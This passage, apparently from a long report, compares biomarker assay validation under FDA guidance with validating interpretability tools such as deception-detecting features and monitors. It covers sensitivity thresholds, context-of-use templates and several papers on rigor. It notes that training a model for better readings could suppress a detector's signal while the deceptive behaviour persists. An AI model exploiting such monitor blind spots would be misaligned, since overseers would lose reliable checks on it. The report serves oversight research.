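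A company first uses the assay to explore whether a drug lowers the protein. It gives the drug to 30 patients and a placebo to another 30, then compares the two averages. Patients would differ even if the assay were perfect, with a standard deviation of, say, 40 units. Adding the assay's error raises this to √(40² + 20²), or about 45 units. The standard error of the difference between the averages is then

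45 × √(2/30) ≈ 11.5 units

By the usual 95% criterion, the smallest difference the company can distinguish from chance is about 23 units (1.96 × 11.5). A perfect assay would lower this only to 20 units, so the company has little reason to pay for a better one.

This calculation assumes that the laboratory spreads both groups' samples across many runs. If it measured the drug group in one run and the placebo group in another, and most of the error came from differences between runs, the groups' averages could easily differ by 28 units even if the drug did nothing. Recruiting more patients would not reduce this error, because everyone in a group would share it.

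Now suppose doctors want to take a patient off the drug if the protein rises by 50 units between two visits. They are comparing the patient with himself, so differences between patients no longer matter, but they also have no group over which to average out the assay's error. The patient's level also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of, say, 15 units. Both readings contain both kinds of variation, so the smallest change that doctors can distinguish from noise by the same 95% criterion is

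1.96 × √2 × √(assay error² + day-to-day variation²)

With an assay error of 20 units, this comes to about 69 units. A rise of 50 units could easily be noise, so the assay is unfit for this decision even though it was good enough for the trial. The next table repeats both calculations for other assay errors.

| Assay error | Smallest difference between groups of 30 | Smallest change in one patient |
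|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 23 units | 69 units |
| 15 units | 22 units | 59 units |
| 10 units | 21 units | 50 units |
| 0 units | 20 units | 42 units |

A fixed limit, such as the 15% used for drugs, would allow an assay that is too noisy for the doctors and rule out much noisier ones that the company could use.

The laboratory may solve the doctors' problem without a new assay. If most of the error comes from differences between runs, the laboratory can freeze the sample from the first visit and measure it again in the same run as the second. With an error of 8 units within a single run, the smallest detectable change falls to about 47 units. This works only if the protein survives freezing, so the laboratory needs stability data that the exploratory trial might not have required.

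All these thresholds protect much better against false alarms than against missed cases. With an assay error of 10 units and a threshold of 50, a patient whose level has truly risen by 50 units would test above the threshold only half the time. The true rise would have to be about 83 units for the test to detect it 90% of the time. If a missed rise could seriously harm the patient, doctors would need either additional measurements or a lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

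### The dispute over the FDA's 2025 guidance

The FDA supports fit-for-purpose validation, but bioanalysts disagree with the agency about where a laboratory should start. The FDA's *Bioanalytical Method Validation for Biomarkers* (2026) is a short, nonbinding guidance document, first issued in January 2025 and reissued in April 2026. It recommends full validation when biomarker data will support a pivotal decision about safety or effectiveness, or the dosing instructions on a drug's label. Companies choose how much validation to do for internal decisions, such as whether to continue developing a drug. According to the trade publication R&D World, the guidance is clear about the most validation a company needs to do but less clear about the least.

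For full validation, the FDA refers companies to M10, a guideline on drug assays from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common technical standards for drug regulation. M10 explicitly excludes biomarkers. The FDA nevertheless recommends it as the starting point, especially for antibody-type assays and chromatography, because laboratories have to answer the same basic questions about drugs and biomarkers:

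- Does the method measure the intended substance?
- How much do the measurements vary?
- Over what range are they reliable?
- How do collection, handling and storage affect them?

The agency accepts that some of M10's criteria will not apply to some biomarkers, and asks companies to justify any differences from M10 in their validation reports.

The European Bioanalysis Forum, an industry group, quickly objected to the guidance. Stephen Lowes, a scientist at the contract laboratory company IQVIA, summarizes the group's two main criticisms in IQVIA's *FDA Guidance for Industry on Bioanalytical Method Validation (BMV) for Biomarkers* (2025). The guidance never mentions context of use, and it refers readers to a guideline that states that it does not cover biomarkers. Lowes finds both criticisms hard to dispute. The only defense he can imagine against the first is that "fit for purpose" already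 implies a context of use. He adds that the acceptable error depends on a biomarker's normal range and on the size and direction of the change that matters, which will not always make the criteria more lenient.

*A European Bioanalysis Forum recommendation for requiring a context-of-use statement* (Cowan, Kunz and colleagues, 2024) makes the person who requests the biomarker data responsible for supplying the statement. This is sensible because the laboratory usually cannot work out the purpose on its own. In the example above, the laboratory could calculate that the assay detects changes of 69 units, but only the doctors could tell it that they needed to detect 50.

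The FDA does not appear to have answered the Forum directly. The 2026 version still recommends starting from M10 and still does not mention context of use. The agency's reasons are clearer in slides about its earlier guidance, which used the same starting point. In them, the FDA said that the validation in companies' submissions ranged from almost none to outstanding. It thought that the approach for drugs should apply fairly closely to drug-like molecules such as testosterone, but that parts might not apply to other kinds of assay.

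Both sides want the amount of validation to depend on the use, so they disagree less than they first appear to. A common starting point makes it harder for a company to submit almost no validation and call it fit for purpose, and it gives reviewers a list of questions to ask about every assay. But the Forum is right that an assay can satisfy every limit in a drug guideline and still be too noisy for the decision. Lowes's compromise is to use M10 as a reference point and let the context of use determine the validation plan, which seems compatible with the FDA's text.

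### A proposal for four tiers of qualification

In fit-for-purpose validation, a laboratory does more to validate an assay as the stakes of its use rise. Friends of Cancer Research, a US advocacy organization, wants the FDA to recognize evidence about biomarkers in similar stages. Its white paper *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) came from a working group that included employees of Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and other companies, which would benefit from an easier route to qualification.

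The group's main complaint is that the present program produces few results. Of the 61 biomarker projects that had entered it by July 2025, 8 had achieved qualification, and about half had not progressed beyond the letter of intent. Applicants who reached the next stage took a median of 32 months to submit a qualification plan after the FDA's decision on their letter. The median was 47 months for surrogate endpoints, which are biomarkers used in place of a clinical benefit to judge a drug. Applicants receive no formal recognition for evidence they complete before qualification.

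The group proposes four tiers instead:

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The assay or other technology measures the biomarker reliably, accurately and reproducibly | Collecting trial data, generating exploratory endpoints and assessing feasibility |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | Early clinical evidence that the biomarker is biologically plausible and the measurement relevant | Exploratory analyses, generating hypotheses and early clinical decision support to guide further development |
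| 3. Development qualification | Clinical evidence that the biomarker is associated with the outcome of interest | Lower- and moderate-risk uses across drug programs, such as choosing which patients to enroll; higher-risk uses, such as some surrogate endpoints, within specific programs |
| 4. Full qualification | Analytical and clinical evidence that supports consistent use across drug programs | Higher-risk uses across programs, including surrogate endpoints and high-impact safety biomarkers, within a defined context of use |

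Applicants could enter at whichever tier their evidence supports and would not have to continue to the next. The FDA could also count experience from an individual drug program. For example, if it had already accepted a biomarker for a decision about one drug, that would support placing the biomarker in tier 3.

Tier 1 separates the measuring tool from the biomarker. If laboratories switch from PCR to DNA sequencing, they may have to repeat the analytical validation, but the evidence linking the biomarker to patients' outcomes could remain valid. This separation would be harder to make for sparse dictionaries, because training a new dictionary replaces the measured features along with the tool.

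The white paper is less convincing when it describes current qualification as largely "all-or-nothing". The FDA can already accept modest evidence for a modest use, as its decision on the kidney composite showed. The tiers would mainly add formal recognition at earlier stages and a clearer account of what applicants need to do next.

A tier number would also be a poor substitute for a context-of-use statement. Friends of Cancer Research expects the evidence within each tier to vary with the biomarker's novelty and intended role, so two biomarkers in tier 3 could have very different evidence behind them. Tier 2 covers both generating hypotheses and early clinical decision support, although a mistake in decision support could do more harm. Companies would still need to check what use the FDA had accepted, and in which patients.

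The tiers are a proposal, and the group calls its table illustrative. Congress would have to change the law before the FDA could formally adopt the tiers, because under section 507 qualification is a single determination based on a complete package of evidence. The FDA could make some of the group's other suggested changes now, such as explaining how applicants can use existing evidence to widen a qualified context of use.

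## The case for tying interpretability evidence to a declared use

The FDA and its critics disagree about where an assay's validation should start, but they agree that nobody can judge an assay without knowing what people will do with its readings. Applied strictly to interpretability, this principle means that a sparse dictionary or attribution graph can be valid only for drawing a stated conclusion and making a stated decision.

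Suppose a company announces that it has validated a "deception" feature. Its engineers might have shown that the feature responds to deceptive text, that suppressing it makes the model more honest, or that it is almost always active when the model deceives someone. Each finding supports a different conclusion. Even if the company specifies which one it means, outsiders can't tell whether the remaining errors matter until they know what decision depends on the feature.

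People in educational testing, medical imaging and drug regulation have already worked out versions of this argument.

### Validity in psychological and educational testing

An employer who hires people based on an intelligence test infers that high scorers have high general ability, and then decides that such people should get the job. Either the inference or the decision can be wrong even if the test is well made.

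According to the argument-based account of validity, validity therefore belongs to the interpretation or use of a score and not to the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, take this account from the testing theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane and apply it to machine-learning benchmarks. They summarize it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is a set of additional assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. The same measurement can support many inferences, but each needs its own assumptions, and more ambitious inferences need more of them.

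Researchers can apply the account in four steps. They state the inference, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They then check the narrower inference the same way. Kane compares the conditions to the spans of a bridge because one failed condition can undermine the whole argument, however strong the others are.

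Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many people took this as progress in image classification generally. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Studies with different image collections found a similar pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong on other images. An engineer can therefore rely on the benchmark to choose between two designs, but a company can't rely on it to learn its product's error rate.

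A deception feature could behave the same way. Its activations might rank transcripts by how suspicious they are on almost any set of prompts, while the share of deceptive transcripts above a fixed cutoff varied widely between sets. The feature would then be good for choosing which transcripts a person reads but bad for estimating how often the model deceives.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a decision as a separate inference with its own conditions. Even someone who knows exactly how well a model performs needs a decision rule that reflects costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and avoids harmful side effects in the wider system.

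Some philosophers and psychologists instead hold the correspondence account, in which a test is valid if the thing it is supposed to measure causes the scores. This view has some force, because if a "deception" feature responds only to the word "lie", a careful statement of its use won't make it a deception detector. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two accounts complementary, which seems right. For many uses, researchers have to check for a causal link between deception and the feature, among other conditions. Some uses don't require that link, since a feature that responds to "lie" could still help someone find conversations about lying.

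At least one AI safety benchmark already has a declared use. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, presents 18 items that test whether language models can distinguish instructions they should follow from text that merely quotes or contains instructions. The benchmark's declared use is to diagnose problems with the items, the scoring rules, the evaluators and particular model configurations. Reynolds excludes certifying a model for deployment, ranking vendors and giving a general safety score, and says each would need its own evidence.

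A pilot of the benchmark shows why the restriction matters. Reynolds had a language model grade 54 outputs and compared its grades with Reynolds's own provisional labels. Agreement ranged from 66.7% to 98.1% depending on the type of label. However, most outputs carried the same few labels, and the grader matched none of the outputs that Reynolds had labeled as risky. The sample is too small to say much about such graders in general, but it shows that a grader can have high average agreement and still fail completely on the cases a safety team would care about most.

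### The FDA researchers' explainability card

The nearest thing to a context-of-use statement for an interpretability tool comes from medical imaging. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), by four FDA researchers, proposes a card to accompany any method that explains an AI device's output. The proposal reflects the researchers' own views, not FDA policy.

One half of the card describes the method, its limitations and how its developers validated it. This half has a context-of-use field, which names the audience, the specific task and the model. The other half reports how well the method does on four criteria, in this order:

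- **Consistency:** similar inputs produce similar explanations.
- **Plausibility:** the explanation agrees with what experts know about the image.
- **Fidelity:** the explanation reflects what the model actually used.
- **Usefulness:** the explanation helps people perform their task.

Lago and colleagues applied the first three criteria to two heatmap methods, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model. Eigen CAM computes the main patterns in the model's internal activations. Ablation CAM removes parts of the model and measures how much the output changes.

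The researchers had trained the model under study to detect lesions in mammograms, using images of fatty breast tissue with lesions 7 mm in radius. It perfectly separated images of fatty tissue with and without lesions. For the test, they used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion, and reduced the lesion radius to 5 mm to make the task harder. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was.

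To test consistency, they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, in one example by 50 degrees. The heatmaps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. To test plausibility, they measured how much each heatmap's most active region overlapped with the lesion. Ablation CAM did significantly better on this test.

To test fidelity, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues scrambled some of the model's weights and, separately, covered the region each heatmap marked most strongly. Covering Ablation CAM's region made the model less accurate, but covering Eigen CAM's region left accuracy largely intact, which suggests that the model hadn't been relying on Eigen CAM's region. In the journal version (2026), they acknowledge that altering an image or a model can reduce accuracy for several reasons, so this kind of test doesn't isolate a change in the model's reasoning.

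Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, which would require medical professionals to do the task with and without the heatmaps. The results therefore favor Ablation CAM for this model and these images, but do not show whether a radiologist should consult it. The card also sets no passing score for any criterion. Lago and colleagues want developers to define and justify the thresholds for each application.

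The order of the criteria also depends on the use, perhaps more than Lago and colleagues intended. They check plausibility before fidelity because they are writing for clinicians, who have little use for an explanation that makes no medical sense. But they also describe a flawed classifier that distinguishes sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted this text would be implausible but faithful. A developer who followed the card's order might discard the heatmap before testing its fidelity. For an auditor looking for such shortcuts, it would be the study's most valuable result. Interpretability researchers looking for deception are usually in the auditor's position, so they would need to check fidelity before plausibility.

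### Influence and consequence as components of risk

The FDA applies similar reasoning to AI models that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance document that asks companies to follow seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
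3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, so a claim that a model is credible is incomplete unless it names the use.

Risk in the third step has two components. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm that could follow from a wrong decision, and the FDA recommends considering both the severity and probability of that harm. Companies rate influence and consequence independently, so they can't lower the consequence rating by pointing out that the model has little influence.

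The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The overall risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of an error are high. The model's output alone would determine who goes home, and a misclassified participant could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

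An AI system checks images of every vial of Drug B to see whether it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA considers the system's influence low and rates the overall risk as medium.

The FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detailed documentation for high-risk models, and may ask for only minimal information about some low-risk ones. Its guidance does not cover drug discovery, where a wrong output might mostly waste chemists' time.

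The Drug B example slightly overstates the value of the second check. Measuring a sample from each batch would catch a machine that underfilled every vial, but it would probably miss a single underfilled vial, so the AI system remains the main protection against isolated errors. This problem could be worse in AI safety. The main reason to want a deception detector is to catch deception that behavioral tests miss, and in those cases the detector may be the only evidence. A developer might still point to its behavioral tests and say that the detector has little influence. A statement of the tool's role therefore needs to specify which errors the other evidence could catch.

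The guidance still appears to be a draft. In mid-2026, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page described it as one, and the trade publication Drug Discovery News listed it as awaiting finalization. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. The basic idea also has support outside the draft. The FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, which it wrote with the European Medicines Agency and released in January 2026, include a clear context of use and risk-based performance assessment among their ten principles.

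### How the cost of each error sets the evidence required

Influence and consequence show which uses need more evidence, but not how much more. In simple cases, some arithmetic can help.

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to hold back a model that may have a serious hidden flaw, and let p be the probability that it does. Holding back a sound model is a false positive and costs C_FP. Releasing a flawed model is a false negative and costs C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of holding the model back is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of releasing it is p × C_FN. Holding it back is cheaper when

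p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If releasing a flawed model is as bad as delaying a sound one, the developer should hold a model back only when it is more likely than not to be flawed. If releasing a flawed model is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to a 1/21 chance of a flaw, or about 5%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so the developer can set it by deciding how many unnecessary delays it would accept to prevent one bad release.

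The threshold determines how good an interpretability tool has to be. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of sound models. If the tool has sensitivity s and finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to

0.10 × (1 − s) / [0.10 × (1 − s) + 0.90 × 0.95]

With a sensitivity of 50%, this is 5.5%, which is still slightly too high for a developer with a cost ratio of 20. With a sensitivity of 95%, it is about 0.6%. The table shows the sensitivity needed to justify release at different cost ratios. The last column gives the number of independent flawed models the tool would have to detect, without a miss, for the developer to be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least that high.

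| Cost of releasing a flawed model, relative to holding back a sound one | Hold back if the probability of a flaw exceeds | Sensitivity needed | Flawed test models, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None, since 10% is already below the threshold | 0 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 57% | 6 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 91% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.1% | 349 |

A tool with 95% sensitivity is more than good enough in the second and third rows but inadequate in the fourth. This is probably the strongest argument for tying evidence to a declared use, because a single required sensitivity for all uses will be too high for some decisions and too low for others.

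The numbers deserve less confidence than the argument. The 10% is invented, and real developers may have little basis for choosing such a figure. The calculation also assumes that the flaws in the test models resemble the one the developer is worried about. Building 349 flawed models would be expensive, and if they all came from a few training recipes, the tool might catch or miss them in groups, so they would provide less evidence than 349 independent models would.

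The cost ratio is also open to dispute. Much of the loss from a delay falls on the developer, while much of the harm from a bad release may fall on the public, so the developer has a reason to choose a low ratio. The arithmetic can't determine the right ratio, but if the developer has to write down the one it chose, others can see it and object.

### A template for interpretability tools

Nobody seems to have published a context-of-use statement for a sparse dictionary or an attribution graph, so the template below is an illustration. It combines parts of the explainability card with parts of the FDA's biomarker statements and draft AI guidance.

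| Field | What the statement should specify | Nearest FDA counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Output and its kind | The activation, label or graph that people will use, and the kind of claim they will base on it, such as representation or mechanistic faithfulness | The biomarker and its category |
| Decision | What someone will do differently depending on the output | The proposed use in drug development; the question of interest in the AI guidance |
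| User | Who will interpret the output, and what training they need | The audience on the explainability card |
| Model and version | The exact model, and the exact dictionary or transcoder | The model on the explainability card; the drug program and assay are looser parallels |
| Layer and input population | Where in the model the tool takes its readings, and on what kinds of prompt | The type of sample, such as urine, and the patient population |
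| Role beside other evidence | Whether the tool decides alone, and which of its errors other tests could catch | Use "in conjunction with traditional measures"; model influence |
| Cost of each error | What happens after a false alarm and after a miss, and the ratio of the costs | The assessment of benefits and risks; decision consequence |
| Conditions that void the statement | Changes after which nobody should rely on the evidence | Stated limits on the qualified use; life cycle maintenance in the AI guidance |

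A biomarker statement consists of a category and a proposed use. It doesn't have to include the consequences of errors, because the FDA weighs those when it reviews an application. Interpretability tools currently have no such reviewer, so the template includes the consequences in the statement. If they were left out, readers might have no way of knowing whether anyone had considered them.

Naming the user also matters more for interpretability tools than for biomarkers. Any company can use a qualified biomarker because the measurement and the cutoff leave fairly little to the analyst's judgment. With an attribution graph, someone has to group features and decide which paths matter. Evidence that the tool's inventors can interpret a graph correctly is therefore weak evidence that a safety reviewer at another company can.

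The conditions that void a context-of-use statement need to be events that someone can observe. "If the model changes substantially" is too vague, because the developer can always say that a change was minor. Better conditions would be that the developer has trained the model further, users have begun writing in a language the tests did not cover, or someone has trained the model to produce better readings on the tool. Training the model for better readings could suppress the signal and leave the behavior in place.

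A developer might still fill in every field and then ignore the statement. It could declare that it will use a feature only to choose experiments, and later mention the same feature's inactivity when it announces a release. The template can't prevent this, but it would make the mismatch easy to point out.

### Five levels of reliance

The decision field could contain almost anything, so the table groups decisions by how heavily they rely on the tool. The five levels are also illustrative, and the right-hand column lists the minimum evidence for each.

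| Level | What people do with the output | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggesting hypotheses | Choose a question to investigate | The result recurs on fresh text and changes when researchers scramble the model's weights |
| 2. Directing other tests | Decide which prompts to try or which transcripts to read | On a set with known problems, the tool finds more of them than random selection or a cheaper method does with the same effort |
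| 3. Supporting a diagnosis | Explain a known failure and choose a repair | Changing the implicated features in the original model has the predicted effects on prompts that played no part in forming the diagnosis, and rival explanations predict them less well |
| 4. Monitoring | Respond to alarms while the model is in use | Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cutoff, on inputs like those in deployment, with repeated checks as the inputs change |
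| 5. Supporting a release claim | Treat the absence of a warning as evidence of safety | A lower bound on sensitivity that is high enough for the stated costs, from realistic reference outcomes that nobody used to build the tool |

Even a hypothesis needs some evidence, such as the test with scrambled weights, one of the fidelity checks that Lago and colleagues describe. Scrambling the weights destroys what the model learned, so an explanation that looks the same afterward can't be explaining what the model learned, and following it up would waste time. Researchers don't need to know the tool's error rates for this purpose, because the experiments that follow should expose a bad hypothesis.

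The danger at the second level is that red-teamers (people who try to provoke bad behavior) will spend less time on topics the tool doesn't flag, and so overlook problems the tool missed. A team can limit this by spending part of its effort on randomly chosen prompts, which also provide an estimate of what the tool is missing.

A diagnosis needs more evidence than correlation. Suppose a model gives bad medical advice whenever a certain feature is active. If the feature merely responds to medical vocabulary, removing it won't fix the advice and may damage good answers. The developers therefore need to predict what intervening on the feature will do, then intervene to test the prediction.

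A feature can be a good monitor if it reliably accompanies a behavior, whether or not it helps produce it. In this respect monitoring requires weaker evidence than diagnosis, but developers also need to know the monitor's error rates and how common the behavior is. The hypothetical detector described earlier was right about fewer than 2 in 100 of the responses it flagged. By the error-cost rule, blocking a flagged response would be worthwhile if a missed deception were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it were 20 times as bad. Evidence for a diagnosis includes none of this information, so a tool that is fit for the third level isn't automatically partway to the fourth.

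A release claim usually relies on the tool finding nothing. A clean result tends to end the search, so a miss may go unnoticed until the model has harmed someone. At the other levels, an output prompts further investigation, which can reveal a mistake. The developer should use a lower bound on the tool's sensitivity, because a tool that caught all six test cases could still miss a third of such cases in general. The developer also needs to know whether the other evidence for release would fail in the same circumstances as the tool.

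The level is only a rough guide to the risk. Monitoring a chatbot for rude replies and monitoring it for help with weapons both belong to the fourth level, but a miss in the second case could do far more harm. The level mainly indicates what kind of evidence the developer needs. How much is enough depends on the harm that errors could cause and on the other evidence, so a developer who reports only the level leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the claim.

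## The case for common standards, for task results, and for waiting

Starting from a declared use is one way to decide how far to trust an interpretability finding. Some researchers would put every method through the same tests. Others would skip most of those tests and see whether the method helps with a task someone cares about. A more pessimistic response is to give current findings little weight until the methods improve.

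### The same tests for every method

Common standards appeal most to people outside the field. A hospital or regulator can't easily compare two methods if each developer chose its own tests. A developer that declares its tool's intended use can also pick a use whose tests the tool already passes.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a framework called TRUST, in which a method earns a grade on each of five tiers. They argue that a fragile method can be worse than none, because it gives people false confidence that they understand an AI system. They graded four methods:

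- **Iterative random forest (iRF)** predicts a biological outcome from many decision trees and reports combinations of inputs that keep recurring when researchers resample the data.
- **CD-T** finds the parts of a language model that contribute to an output. The model in this case classified prostate cancers from pathology reports.
- **SPEX** hides parts of a prompt to find which combinations of words affect the answer. The test questions required facts from several documents.
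- **Generative causal testing (GCT)** proposes which concepts activate a region of the brain, then generates stories to test the proposal on people in a scanner.

| Tier | What the method has to do | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | Explain an accurate model faithfully, in a way that helps particular people with a particular task | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
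| 2. Epistemic grounding | Hold up when independent experts review it, ideally without knowing which outputs are controls | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3. Semantic understanding | Give stable outputs that different groups of people interpret the same way | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Scope transferability | Work on dozens of tasks, including some with known answers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
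| 5. Prospective validation | Suggest new experiments or interventions that then succeed | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

Yu helped develop all four methods, and the framework grew out of the work on iRF, so iRF's high grades are weak evidence that the tiers measure the right things. iRF's grade for prospective validation also depends on only a few new experiments. In a study of heart disease, laboratory work confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that iRF suggested. In a study of fruit flies, 16 of the 20 pairs it suggested matched experiments already published by other scientists, which is encouraging but is not prospective validation.

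The framework is closer to use-specific validation than its name suggests. Developers must identify a task and the people who will perform it at the bottom tier, and define where the method applies at the fourth. CD-T loses marks because its output shows how computation flows through the model, which urologists can't readily translate into clinical reasons. An engineer debugging the same model might not need that translation and could reasonably give CD-T a higher grade on the same evidence.

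The framework does not account for the consequences of errors. Sanchez and Yu give iRF the top grade because most of the interactions it reported turned out to be real. That matters to a biologist choosing experiments, who may not mind if iRF missed dozens of others. But a developer who treats a clean result as evidence of safety cares mainly about what the tool missed, so a method could earn the top grade and still be unfit to support a release claim.

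### A stated causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want a common language rather than a common set of grades. They ask researchers to state three things:

- the **estimand**, the exact quantity that would answer the question;
- the **intervention class**, the changes to the model that researchers would have to make to measure it;
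- the **equivalence class**, the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

They also sort evidence by a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence at one level does not support claims at the next. Their example is refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around refusal.

| Evidence | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
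|---|---|---|
| Association: activations at a layer predict refusal | People can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on one successful jailbreak, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that case | It would work on other prompts |

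In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. They judged a claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result may reflect ambiguous wording as much as overclaiming.

The equivalence class is probably the least familiar of the three, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose two numbers, a text's sentiment s and its topic t, are enough to rebuild a model's activations. Their sum and difference, u = s + t and v = s − t, are also enough, because s = (u + v)/2 and t = (u − v)/2. Both pairs give the same reconstruction error, so comparing errors doesn't show which pair the model uses. A sparsity penalty narrows the choice, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can score about equally well.

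Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the task. A classifier can recover sentiment by adding u and v, but someone who raises u to make a text more positive will also change its topic. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and expect classifying text to require a weaker guarantee than editing individual pieces of a model's knowledge.

Their proposal would make the causal claim in a context-of-use statement precise, but it wouldn't replace the rest of the statement. For example, researchers might establish that suppressing a feature raises the refusal rate by 12 percentage points on a stated set of prompts. A safety team would still have to decide whether 12 points is enough, which depends on what happens when the model fails to refuse.

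### Scientific criteria and shared review

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that any interpretability claim be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A test should be able to prove the claim wrong, researchers should be able to find the same mechanism again, and they should be able to use the claim to predict what the model will do in new conditions.

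They explain the need for prediction with the example of a translation model that uses the masculine Spanish word for "doctor" and a neuron that seems to cause this. If every doctor in the training text was a man and every man was a doctor, the neuron could be detecting either doctors or men. Both interpretations would be reproducible on similar text, but only the first would show that the model infers gender from profession. To tell which is correct, researchers have to predict how the neuron will respond in unfamiliar cases, such as a man with another job.

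Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on three criteria and find that none meets all three. They give sparse autoencoders a failing rating on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the other two criteria. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, do better on reproducibility but also get a "maybe" on the other two.

The kind of reproducibility that matters depends on the use. A company that monitors a model with one fixed dictionary needs the same feature to respond consistently as the inputs change. It matters less whether a second dictionary would contain that feature. A scientist who claims that the model itself represents a concept has more reason to worry if retraining the dictionary makes the feature disappear.

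Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want researchers to develop shared guidelines for checking such claims. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A later study found that both were partly right, but that their results were hard to compare because their methods differed.

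Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, then turn the practices that work into guidelines. Software would trace which evidence each claim depends on, so that a flaw in one experiment would prompt people to reconsider the claims built on it. They want the guidelines to set only minimal requirements and remain open to revision. They warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is correct.

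They illustrate an audit with a hypothetical model that labels descriptions of patients as urgent or non-urgent. In the example, researchers have used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find the components that recognize signs of a heart attack. The researchers measured success by the probability of the "urgent" label. The auditors recalculate the results using the difference between the two labels' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Several supposedly important components now show little effect, so the auditors reject the main claim.

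For example, suppose patching raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 32% and that of "non-urgent" from 30% to 48%, while the model becomes less likely to produce some other word. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. That ratio is 2 to 3 before and after patching, so the logit difference is unchanged and the component has had no effect on the choice between the labels.

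Lan and colleagues treat the original metric as a serious error, and they are right if a hospital's software picks whichever label scores higher. But if the software alerts a nurse whenever the probability of "urgent" exceeds 25%, the component matters a great deal, because it raises this patient's probability above that threshold. Even a sensible guideline about metrics can lead to the wrong conclusion until someone specifies how the hospital will use the output.

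### Results on a task instead of a formal statement

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind would spend less time on such arguments. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they report that they have largely moved from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks to working directly on safety problems. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a goal they can't measure directly and give objective feedback. They consider a proxy good enough if success on it would make them more confident that they had made progress toward that goal.

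This view came partly from their work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team had judged the autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Lower error seemed better, but the team didn't know how low it had to be or what a given improvement would make possible. They say they learned far more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, though many results were disappointing.

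Nanda and colleagues leave some room for curiosity because they think open-ended exploration can produce important insights. But they warn that a question can be intellectually satisfying without being important, and they want researchers to stay grounded enough to avoid searching endlessly without results.

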